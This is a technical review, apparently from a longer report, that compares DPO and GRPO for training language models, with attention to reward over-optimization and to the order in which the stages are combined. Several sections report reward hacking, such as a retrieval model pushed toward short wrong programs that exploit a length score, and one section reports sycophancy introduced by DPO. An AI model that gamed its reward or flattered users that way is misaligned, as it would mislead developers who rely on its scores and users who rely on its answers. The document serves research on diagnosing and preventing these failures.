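You, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ProRetrieval*, report a case that looks like reward hacking with a rule-based reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to find products or emails that match a request. The model writes a short program that combines a database filter with searches by text and, for products, by image. The reward is the sum of four scores:

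| Part of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| The program has the required format | 0 or 1 |
| The program runs | 0 or 1 |
| The first result matches the request | 0 to 1 |
| The program is short enough | 0 to 1 |

After the researchers fine-tuned the model on correct programs, its first result was right for 68.0% of the product searches in the test set. GRPO then raised this accuracy to 80.9% by step 300, but it began to decline after step 550 and had fallen sharply by step 1,200. With DAPO, the GRPO variant with separate clipping limits, accuracy peaked at 80.8% at step 420 and stayed stable.

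You et al. attribute the fall to reward hacking. They say the model found degenerate programs that were valid but exploited loopholes in the reward. They do not report how many programs did this.

The reward's design makes this explanation plausible. A short, valid program that finds the wrong product scores 3 out of 4, the same as a program that finds the right product but gets no credit for length. After fine-tuning, 99.7% of programs ran, so the first two scores were nearly always equal within a group and cancelled out. If all four rollouts in a group found the wrong product, their rewards could then differ only in the length score. Rewards of 3.00, 2.98, 2.98 and 2.96 would give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so GRPO would push strongly toward the shortest wrong program. You et al. report that moderate changes to the weights made little difference to performance, but equal weights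 still leave this loophole open.

A fall in accuracy does not prove hacking, though. The test measures the same thing as the third part of the reward, so if accuracy also fell on the training requests, that part of the reward fell too. The policy might have made up for that with shorter programs, which would be hacking. Or it might have been collapsing for some other reason, as GRPO did in Deng and colleagues' search experiments, where the likelihood of correct answers fell. Counting the degenerate programs and tracking each part of the reward would help distinguish these explanations.

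It is also unclear why DAPO was more stable. You and colleagues credit its unequal clipping limits, which they say restrict increases in probability, but their settings loosened the limit on increases (0.28, compared with 0.2 for GRPO) and tightened the limit on decreases (0.1, compared with 0.2). If clipping helped, the tighter limit on decreases is a more likely reason. They also credit DAPO's dynamic sampling, which replaces groups of responses that all get the same reward, but they did not test the changes separately. They ran each method with only one seed, so the difference between GRPO and DAPO could also be partly luck.

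On email searches, both methods were still stable at step 843, although GRPO began to decline well before then on product searches. You et al. suggest that longer, more structured programs make the problem worse. The email programs also started at 89.1% accuracy, which would leave fewer groups in which every rollout was wrong.

### Counts of human choices are also a proxy

A vote count only estimates what people prefer, and the estimate can be very poor when there are few votes. A table of votes may therefore be exploitable even though people cast every vote.

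Suppose listeners choose one equalizer setting both times they hear it, and another 600 times out of 1,000. The first scores 100% and the second 60%, although two votes are almost no evidence. A setting that pleases only half of listeners has a 25% chance of winning both votes, so among 100 such settings with two votes each, about 25 would get a perfect score. All of them would rank above the setting chosen 600 times, even though it is better than any of them.

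Smoothing reduces this error, for example by adding imaginary votes to every setting. With one extra vote for and one against, the first setting scores 3/4, or 75%, and the second still scores 60%. With five for and five against, the first scores 58% and the second just under 60%, which is the right order. But a rare setting that everyone loves would also drop to 58%, and the votes alone are not enough to tell the two kinds of setting apart.

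Stylianou and colleagues instead smoothed their reward surface by counting each vote partly toward nearby settings. This doesn't change an isolated setting's score, because widening the bump around its two votes changes the accepted and offered densities equally, so their ratio stays the same. Smoothing helps only when the bumps of other settings overlap with that setting's bump. If eight nearby votes, four of them favorable, each counted half as much as the first setting's own two votes, its score would be 4/6, or 67%, which is much closer to the truth but still above 60%.

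Their study had about 3,000 reactions per request, far more than in this example, but they were spread over a square of 144 one-by-one-unit cells, an average of 21 per cell. Three of the four sources did not choose settings at random, so some cells probably had far fewer. If the random program supplied a quarter of the reactions, it alone would add about five per cell. A setting that pleases half of listeners would get five favorable reactions out of five about 3% of the time, so 100 such cells would produce about three false peaks before smoothing.

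Training on the highest points of the surface selects for these errors, because a setting that scored too high by chance is more likely to be a peak. Peak injection in the equalizer study therefore led DPO to treat any false peaks as real preferences. GRPO also moves toward false peaks, but only those it samples. The listening test suggests that the combined model's settings were not mostly noise, but it cannot show how much of the gain from peaks was real.

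### DPO and GRPO under a learned reward model

Hacking is easier to detect when there is a reward model, because the developer can compare the reward model's score with an independent judgment. Fu and colleagues did this for GRPO on four base models, with DPO as a baseline. They trained GRPO on a learned reward. They trained DPO on the human preferences in Anthropic's helpfulness data and used the reward model only to evaluate it. GPT-5-nano compared each policy's answers with those of its starting model on 256 test prompts.

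| Base model | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Stable, with mild hacking late in training | Slightly lower win rate than GRPO |
| Gemma2-9B | Win rate declined late as the reward rose | Best final win rate |
| Llama3.1-8B | Win rate fell from about 68% to 52% as the reward rose | About 74% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Win rate rose to about 84% | About 77% |

Which method did worse therefore depended on the base model. Hacking was clearest with Llama3.1-8B, where DPO ended with a lower reward than GRPO but a much higher win rate. Choosing between the two policies by reward model score would have selected the wrong one.

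With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to about 3 percentage points. The gap on Llama3.1-8B is far too large to be due to chance in the evaluation, but the 7-point gap on Qwen3-4B-Base is less certain. The study does not report repeat training runs for these comparisons.

These results show that a model trained with GRPO can hack its reward model, but not that DPO is safe from over-optimization. Fu and colleagues trained DPO on only 10% to 20% of the dataset. In the runs by Rafailov and colleagues that allowed a large KL divergence, quality peaked about 25% of the way through the first pass over the data. Fu and colleagues may therefore have stopped DPO before quality began to decline, although the datasets and models were different, so the percentages may not transfer.

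### Remedies and their costs

The most basic remedy is to check the policy with a measure it has not trained on. For a verifier, this could be a separate set of tests or requests that people wrote independently. You et al. tested their best product-search models on 300 new requests written by people. GRPO scored 78.3% and DAPO 79.3%, only slightly below their results on the original test, so neither model's peak performance depended on quirks of the automatically generated requests.

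Such checks take more data than developers often use. To detect a 3-point drop in win rate between two checkpoints, with a standard error of 1.5 points for the difference, developers would need about 2,200 prompts per checkpoint if the results were independent. If they repeatedly use the same prompts to choose settings, they gradually begin to optimize for the check too.

Early stopping uses these checks to keep the best version of the model rather than the last. This was enough for GRPO in the retrieval study, where its best checkpoint scored within 0.1 points of DAPO's. But the developer has to save and test many checkpoints, and stopping does not fix the flaw in the reward. It also ends learning, so a model that cannot yet solve hard problems without exploiting that flaw would not learn to do so.

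Limiting the reward can make it less critical to stop training at the right time. Fu and colleagues propose PAR (preference as reward), which compares a rollout's reward r with the reward r_ref of an answer from the reference model and trains on σ(r − r_ref). This value never exceeds 1, so raising an already high reward gains little. They found that very high scores from the reward model were poor guides to quality. In the PPO experiment that ended with a win rate of 0.1% without PAR, PAR reached 70.8%. With GRPO on Llama3.1-8B, PAR only reduced the damage, and the win rate ended near 62% instead of 52%. On Qwen3-4B-Base, where the original reward caused no sustained hacking, PAR slightly lowered the final win rate, from about 84% to 81%.

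Bounding the reward helps less with a verifier or a table of votes, because those scores already have a maximum. The reward in the retrieval study, for example, could not exceed 4. Limiting the size of a score also does not fix one that gives wrong answers the maximum.

KL control keeps the policy closer to answers for which the score is more likely to be reliable. In Fu and colleagues' PPO runs, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward but improved the win rate. The retrieval study used only 0.001. A stronger penalty might have delayed the decline, but You and colleagues did not report testing one. A strong constraint also blocks useful changes. In the equalizer study, raising DPO β improved the smaller model's format but made its valid settings less popular on the surface. Replacing DPO with χPO would target the constraint at poorly covered answers, but it would also make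 the policy slow to adopt a rare answer that is better.

A stronger verifier addresses the flaw directly. In the retrieval study, for example, the developers could give credit for length only when the first result is right, so that a short wrong program would score no higher than a long one. They could also check more than the first result. With stricter rules, however, more groups will contain only failures and provide no signal, and more thorough tests take longer to run on every rollout. If developers use a language model to check what a rule cannot, they bring back a neural network whose errors the policy can exploit.

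Fresh human judgments can catch problems that every automatic score misses. Huang and colleagues note that collecting new feedback on the policy's answers during training reduces over-optimization but is costly and often impractical. Human judges also disagree with each other. When two researchers on Fu and colleagues' team independently judged the same 200 pairs, they agreed on 78%, and each agreed with GPT-5-nano on about 75%. Detecting small changes in quality would require more judges or more pairs.

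For a table of votes, developers can reduce the cost by collecting new judgments only on the answers that the policy has come to favor. In the earlier example, one setting won both of its first two votes. If it really pleased only half of listeners, 20 more votes would bring its expected total to 12 out of 22, or 55%, and it would usually drop below the setting with 600 votes out of 1,000, or 60%.

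## Does combining the two methods help, and in which order?

Several open model families use DPO first and then reinforcement learning. The equalizer study used the reverse order. A developer can also alternate between the two methods or add their losses together. These designs differ in which reference model they use and where their preference pairs and rewards come from.

| Design | Reference model | Who writes the pairs | Source of the signal |
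|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, then GRPO | The starting model for DPO; the DPO model for GRPO, if it has a KL penalty | Usually other models or the starting model, before training | Labels on the pairs for DPO; a verifier or other scorer for GRPO |
| GRPO, then DPO | The starting model for GRPO; the GRPO model for DPO | The GRPO model | One score can serve both stages |
| Repeated alternation | The model from the previous stage | The latest GRPO model | A scorer rewards the rollouts and also sorts them into pairs |
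| One joint loss | The starting model or a recent copy of the policy | The current policy | One score, which supplies the rewards and labels the pairs |

In theory, the order of the two stages need not matter. Suppose each stage uses the previous stage's model as its reference and reaches the optimal policy from DPO's derivation. Leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the final policy is

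$$\pi(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,y)}{\beta_{\mathrm{DPO}}}+\frac{r_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(x,y)}{\beta_{\mathrm{GRPO}}}\right)$$

The two terms in the exponent have the same sum in either order. If DPO triples the odds of one answer over another and GRPO doubles them, the odds grow sixfold whichever method is applied first.

Real training departs from this ideal. GRPO samples from the policy it starts with, so an earlier DPO stage changes which answers it can learn from, and an earlier GRPO stage changes the answers available for DPO pairs. Developers also stop training before either stage reaches its optimum, and many drop GRPO's KL penalty. Without that penalty, nothing keeps the policy close to the first stage's result, so a long second stage can undo that result.

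### DPO first

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes this design in detail for two open reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The developers fine-tuned each model on worked reasoning, then trained it with DPO on answer pairs for 200,000 prompts. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer in each pair, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the dispreferred one. The developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, without comparing the two.

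The last stage used a version of GRPO that includes several changes from DAPO and Dr. GRPO and has no KL penalty, so it needs no reference model. Programs scored the mathematics, code and instruction-following answers. Qwen3-32B judged the answers to general chat prompts, about a fifth of the total, so the pipeline still used a neural scorer even though it trained no reward model.

The table gives scores after each stage. The averages were calculated for this report from the published scores on 17 tests, one of which combines several safety measures. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and IFBench, like IFEval, tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

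| Test | 7B: fine-tuned | 7B: + DPO | 7B: + RL | 32B: fine-tuned | 32B: + DPO | 32B: + RL | 32B: longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.1 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 76.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
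| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO added about 2 points to the average score of both the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models. Reinforcement learning then added 2.8 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger. The two stages improved different skills. Most of the gain on LiveCodeBench came from DPO. Instruction following got slightly worse with DPO and much better with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it directly.

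DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter model's chat score by 9.5 points, but the longer reinforcement learning run erased all of that gain, even though the training still included chat prompts. When the developers repeated evaluations, scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 0.9 on IFEval. Evaluation noise is therefore unlikely to explain these changes, though these figures do not include variation between training runs.

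Earlier models from the same developers used the same order. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), DPO raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 3.7 points at 1 billion parameters, 4.5 at 7 billion, 5.4 at 13 billion and 7.1 at 32 billion, before training with verifiable rewards.

*Tulu 3* (2024) also put DPO before training on verifiable rewards, but it used PPO rather than GRPO for the second stage, so it is only indirect evidence about combining DPO with GRPO. For preference training, PPO with a learned reward model had a slightly lower average score than DPO and used fourteen times as much machine time (about 28 hours on two machines, compared with about 4 hours on one). The developers therefore did most of their preference training with DPO and used PPO mainly for verifiable rewards.

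### Would more reinforcement learning do as well?

A model can improve after each stage without needing both. Olmo 3 tested whether DPO was needed by also starting reinforcement learning directly from the fine-tuned model, and found that reinforcement learning brought greater improvements when it followed DPO. This supports including DPO but doesn't show which order is better, because the paper did not try DPO after reinforcement learning.

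The two runs may also have used different prompts. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the developers had the starting model attempt each prompt eight times and removed those it solved more than 62.5% of the time, so a stronger starting model would leave a harder set of prompts.

One possible reason for the benefit is that DPO makes GRPO's groups more informative. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, only 15% of groups of eight rollouts contain a correct answer. If DPO raises the success rate to 10%, that share rises to 57%, so GRPO gets a signal from nearly four times as many groups.

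DPO also added outside information, since its pairs contained answers from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. But copying that model does not explain the gain, because further fine-tuning on its answers made the Olmo model worse. The developers built on delta learning, the idea that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than how good either one is. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested this with much weaker answers, using a 3-billion-parameter model for the preferred ones and a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, with about a third of the gain coming from AlpacaEval. The experiment shows that DPO can help without a stronger teacher, but not how much of the gain would remain after reinforcement learning.

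Extra computing time is a less likely explanation for DPO's contribution to Olmo 3, because reinforcement learning used much more of it than DPO did. The reinforcement learning run for the 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 days at first and six once the software was improved. Still, extending reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model from 750 to 2,300 steps raised its average score by 2.9 points, more than DPO had added, and performance had not fully leveled off.

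### Problems that start in the DPO stage

The same preference pairs do not help every model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) used a DPO dataset from Olmo 3 to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many expert subnetworks. At first, DPO lowered the model's accuracy on benchmarks, even though training converged.

They suspected the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the experts, which they had set up for the higher learning rates of earlier stages. DPO changed the top-ranked expert for 54% of tokens with these mechanisms on, but only 5% with them off. The adjusted training improved helpfulness while preserving reasoning. A DPO stage may therefore fail because of the training setup rather than the pairs or the order of stages.

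DPO can also introduce sycophantic behavior that later training doesn't remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 went along with a user's view instead of correcting it. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning stage. The model's DPO data combined 125,000 pairs based on model size, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. Training only on the judged pairs led to less sycophancy than training only on the pairs based on model size.

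Running GRPO after DPO corrects a fault in the DPO model only if the fault affects the score. A verifier for mathematics or code, for example, does not reward the model for being less sycophantic in ordinary conversation.

### Does cautious DPO make later reward hacking worse?

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that more conservative DPO leads to more reward hacking in later online training. A high DPO β may therefore be a risky starting point, even though it keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

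They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β, then continued each run online with school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The online reward came from three small reward models, also trained on UltraFeedback, so this is not a study of training without a reward model. The online method normalized rewards much as GRPO does, and each DPO model served as its own reference. The measure of hacking compares the growth of the average learned reward, r̄, with the growth of the true accuracy, a:

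$$G(t)=\frac{\bar r(t)}{|\bar r(0)|+\varepsilon}-\frac{a(t)}{|a(0)|+\varepsilon}$$

Here t is the training step and ε is a tiny constant. Sahoo and colleagues added up the positive values of G over each run and got 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

The experiment does not show that DPO caused this rise, because β also set the strength of the online KL penalty, so the runs differed in both stages. Before an adjustment for how far the policy had moved, the penalty was 7.7 times as strong in the most conservative run as in the least conservative one. There were also only three runs, and three unrelated numbers have a one-in-six chance of appearing in increasing order, so an exact test could not give the reported p-value of below 0.05 for the ranking.

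The measure itself has a more serious problem. The gap was negative for most of the training and reached about −3 million in the run with the lowest β. In Sahoo and colleagues' formula, a negative gap means that the reward grew less than accuracy did, but they interpret it as a sign that the learned reward overestimates performance. The extreme values almost certainly come from dividing by a starting value close to zero. For example, if the model got no answers right in the first evaluation and 36% right later, the gap would be about −3 million. Each run also starts from different values, so the three totals are not on a common scale.

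The proposed mechanism has little support either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β reduces the policy's entropy, so its answers vary less and are easier to push toward the reward models' mistakes. But all three DPO models started with nearly the same entropy, about 0.81 to 0.82, and the most conservative one gained a little during online training.

Their mathematics also contradicts their proposition that entropy does not rise with β, since the derivative in the appendix shows that entropy does not fall as β increases. In the earlier example with a curt and a polite answer, for instance, raising β from 0.5 to 1 lowers the polite answer's probability from 0.83 to 0.64, which raises the entropy from 0.45 to 0.65.

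One measured trend does fit the argument. The three reward models' scores for the answers differed more in the runs with higher β, with average disagreement rising from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09. This justifies testing the idea again with the online penalty held fixed and several seeds for each β, but not yet lowering DPO β before GRPO, particularly if a verifier will supply the reward.

### GRPO first

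When GRPO comes first, the model it trains can serve as DPO's starting model, its reference model and the source of answers for its preference pairs. In the equalizer study, the pairs came from the GRPO model's answers and the added peaks of the reward surface.

Stylianou and colleagues applied GRPO before DPO because they expected GRPO to teach the model the format reliably but miss some of the settings that people like best. DPO could then teach the model those settings. However, adding DPO raised the score in only four of the ten configurations.

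A successful GRPO stage may also make DPO harder, because once nearly all of the model's answers are valid, few malformed ones are left to serve as dispreferred answers. When both answers in a pair are valid, they share the opening bracket, so it cancels out of the DPO loss and the pair does nothing to preserve it. Of the seven GRPO models with perfect formatting, five kept it after DPO, and two fell to 74% and 78% valid answers. A shortage of malformed examples could explain those two failures, but not why the other five models kept their formatting. Developers could test this explanation by adding malformed answers from the untrained model to the pairs.

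Running GRPO before DPO suits cases where people have to label the pairs. The developer can first teach the format with a simple rule, then ask people to compare only usable answers. In the equalizer study, the same surface scored both stages, so the added peaks were DPO's only new information about what people wanted.

### Alternating between GRPO and DPO

A developer can turn this sequence into a loop. GRPO trains the policy for a while and produces rollouts, a verifier sorts some of them into pairs, and DPO trains on the pairs. The next round of GRPO starts from the DPO model. Stylianou and colleagues note that earlier hybrids of online and offline training for reasoning and for generating media relied on learned verifiers or reward models.

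To show that alternation helps, a study has to compare it with repeated rounds of a single method. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, found that repetition alone can bring large gains. Their method trains the model so that the gap between DPO's implicit rewards for two answers matches the gap between a judge's scores, rather than using only which answer won. The judge was a 340-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the ground truth in both training and evaluation.

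Each round used the previous round's model as both the starting point and the reference. With a 70-billion-parameter model, online training won 85.5% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model on AlpacaEval prompts after one round and 93.8% after three. Offline training won 81.0% after one round and also improved with each round, and the gap between the two methods narrowed.

Part of this benefit may come from loosening the KL constraint. If each round reached its optimum, K rounds with a refreshed reference model would give

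$$\pi_K(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{K\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

A single round with β/K would reach the same policy. In the example with the curt and polite answers, two rounds at β = 1 raise the polite answer's probability to 0.83, the same as one round at β = 0.5. Refreshing the reference model may still make training easier, because each round requires a smaller change, and new answers may improve coverage. But a fair comparison should also include a lower β without refreshing.

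### One joint loss

A joint loss trains on both objectives in every update. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* tested the combination

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GroupDPO}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}$$

on mathematics, with α set to 0.01 or 0.001. GroupDPO is the version of online DPO that pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one, and the GRPO term used the same verifier's marks as rewards. The researchers found no substantial difference in validation reward or entropy between this loss, GroupDPO alone and semi-online DPO.

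The small values of α do not fully explain this. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and the policy still matches the reference model. According to the published formulas, with the study's DPO β of 0.1, the GRPO term is 40% as large as the DPO term at α = 0.01 and 4% as large at α = 0.001.

A better explanation is that the DPO and GRPO terms do nearly the same thing in this setting. The researchers' online DPO runs on mathematics updated the reference model after every step, which reset all the implicit rewards to zero. DPO then gives every pair for a prompt the same weight, so its gradient for that prompt points in the same direction as GRPO's, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty. If the joint runs used the same setting, adding GRPO would mostly have made the updates larger, and Adam largely cancels such changes in scale. The remaining effect would be to give more weight to prompts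 where about half the answers were correct.

The test therefore provides little evidence about joint losses whose two parts use different information. For example, a developer could apply DPO to recorded human preferences and GRPO to new answers that a verifier checks for format. HyPO similarly uses recorded pairs in one part of its loss and a KL penalty on new samples in the other.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches by changing the loss itself. Their online method samples four answers per prompt, as GRPO might, and raises or lowers each one according to

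$$w_k=\mathrm{softmax}(\eta r)_k-\mathrm{softmax}(\hat r)_k$$

where r is the judge's reward, η sets its scale and r̂ is DPO's implicit reward. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities, so the weight always lies between −1 and 1, and it reaches zero once the two sets of rewards have the same gaps. Suppose all the implicit rewards are zero and the scaled rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The best answer gets a weight of 0.23 and each of the others −0.08. As the best answer's implicit reward pulls ahead of the others' by 1 point, these weights shrink to zero.

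On AlpacaEval prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model won 85.5% of comparisons with this loss and 76.1% with RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group. The 8-billion-parameter model won 77.9% and 74.8%. RLOO training also broke down partway through a run, while training with the new loss stayed stable in every run. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the larger models had only one run each and the reward signal was learned.

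### Order, data, computing time and the reference model

Most of these studies changed something else along with the order or number of stages.

| Study | Comparison | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | Reinforcement learning with and without an earlier DPO stage | Extra pairs, extra computing time and possibly the prompts |
| Stylianou and colleagues | GRPO with and without a later DPO stage | Added peaks, an extra hour of training and a refreshed reference model |
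| Sahoo and colleagues | Online training after three versions of DPO | The strength of the online KL penalty |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | Different numbers of rounds | Total training and the reference model |
| *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* | DPO with and without a GRPO term | Little, since one score on the same group of answers can supply both terms |

The joint-loss test is the best controlled, but it applies both methods at once, so it doesn't test their order. None of these studies compared DPO before GRPO with GRPO before DPO using the same data and computing time.

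The closest test of order is a pair of runs by the Meta researchers, who trained on mathematics and chat in opposite orders, using online DPO in both stages. Training on chat second erased the whole gain in mathematics, leaving accuracy on MATH-500 close to the 35.0% of a model trained only on chat. Training on chat first gave good results on both tasks. However, order was not the only difference between the runs, because the two final stages used different values of β and only the mathematics stage updated its reference model.

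A direct test would start four runs from the same model, with the same preference pairs, prompts and scorer. Two runs would combine DPO and GRPO in opposite orders, and the other two would spend the full computing budget on DPO alone and GRPO alone. Keeping the pairs the same means DPO cannot train on new pairs generated by the GRPO model, but two more runs could allow this to measure how much fresh pairs add. Either all runs should refresh the reference model halfway through or all should keep the original, and each run needs several seeds.

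### Choosing an order

Running DPO first is reasonable when a developer already has useful preference pairs and the starting model's answers rarely receive a reward. DPO takes little compute, and it can raise the success rate enough for GRPO to learn from more prompts. Finishing with GRPO also suits products whose outputs must pass a strict check, because GRPO can directly penalize the malformed answers that DPO has made more likely.

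Running GRPO before DPO makes sense when a simple rule can score the basic requirements and the final goal is a matter of taste. The DPO stage should then add information the rule lacks, such as new human comparisons of the GRPO model's answers. Format should also be checked again after DPO, since DPO can lower a format score that was perfect after GRPO.

Adding an online stage may not help if recorded pairs are the only source of information. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained a new reward model on their pairs and used it for online training. The resulting 70-billion-parameter model won 52.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval prompts, while a model trained with offline DPO on the same kind of pairs won 82.2%. In such cases they recommend repeated rounds of offline training, with people labeling new answers each time.

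When two goals conflict, mixing their prompts in a single stage may work better than training on one goal after the other. The Meta researchers' mixed run kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics, though its chat scores were lower than those of either sequence. Developers who train in stages should save and test the model after each one. The version of Olmo 3 with the highest AlpacaEval score for chat was the 32-billion-parameter model after DPO, before any reinforcement learning.
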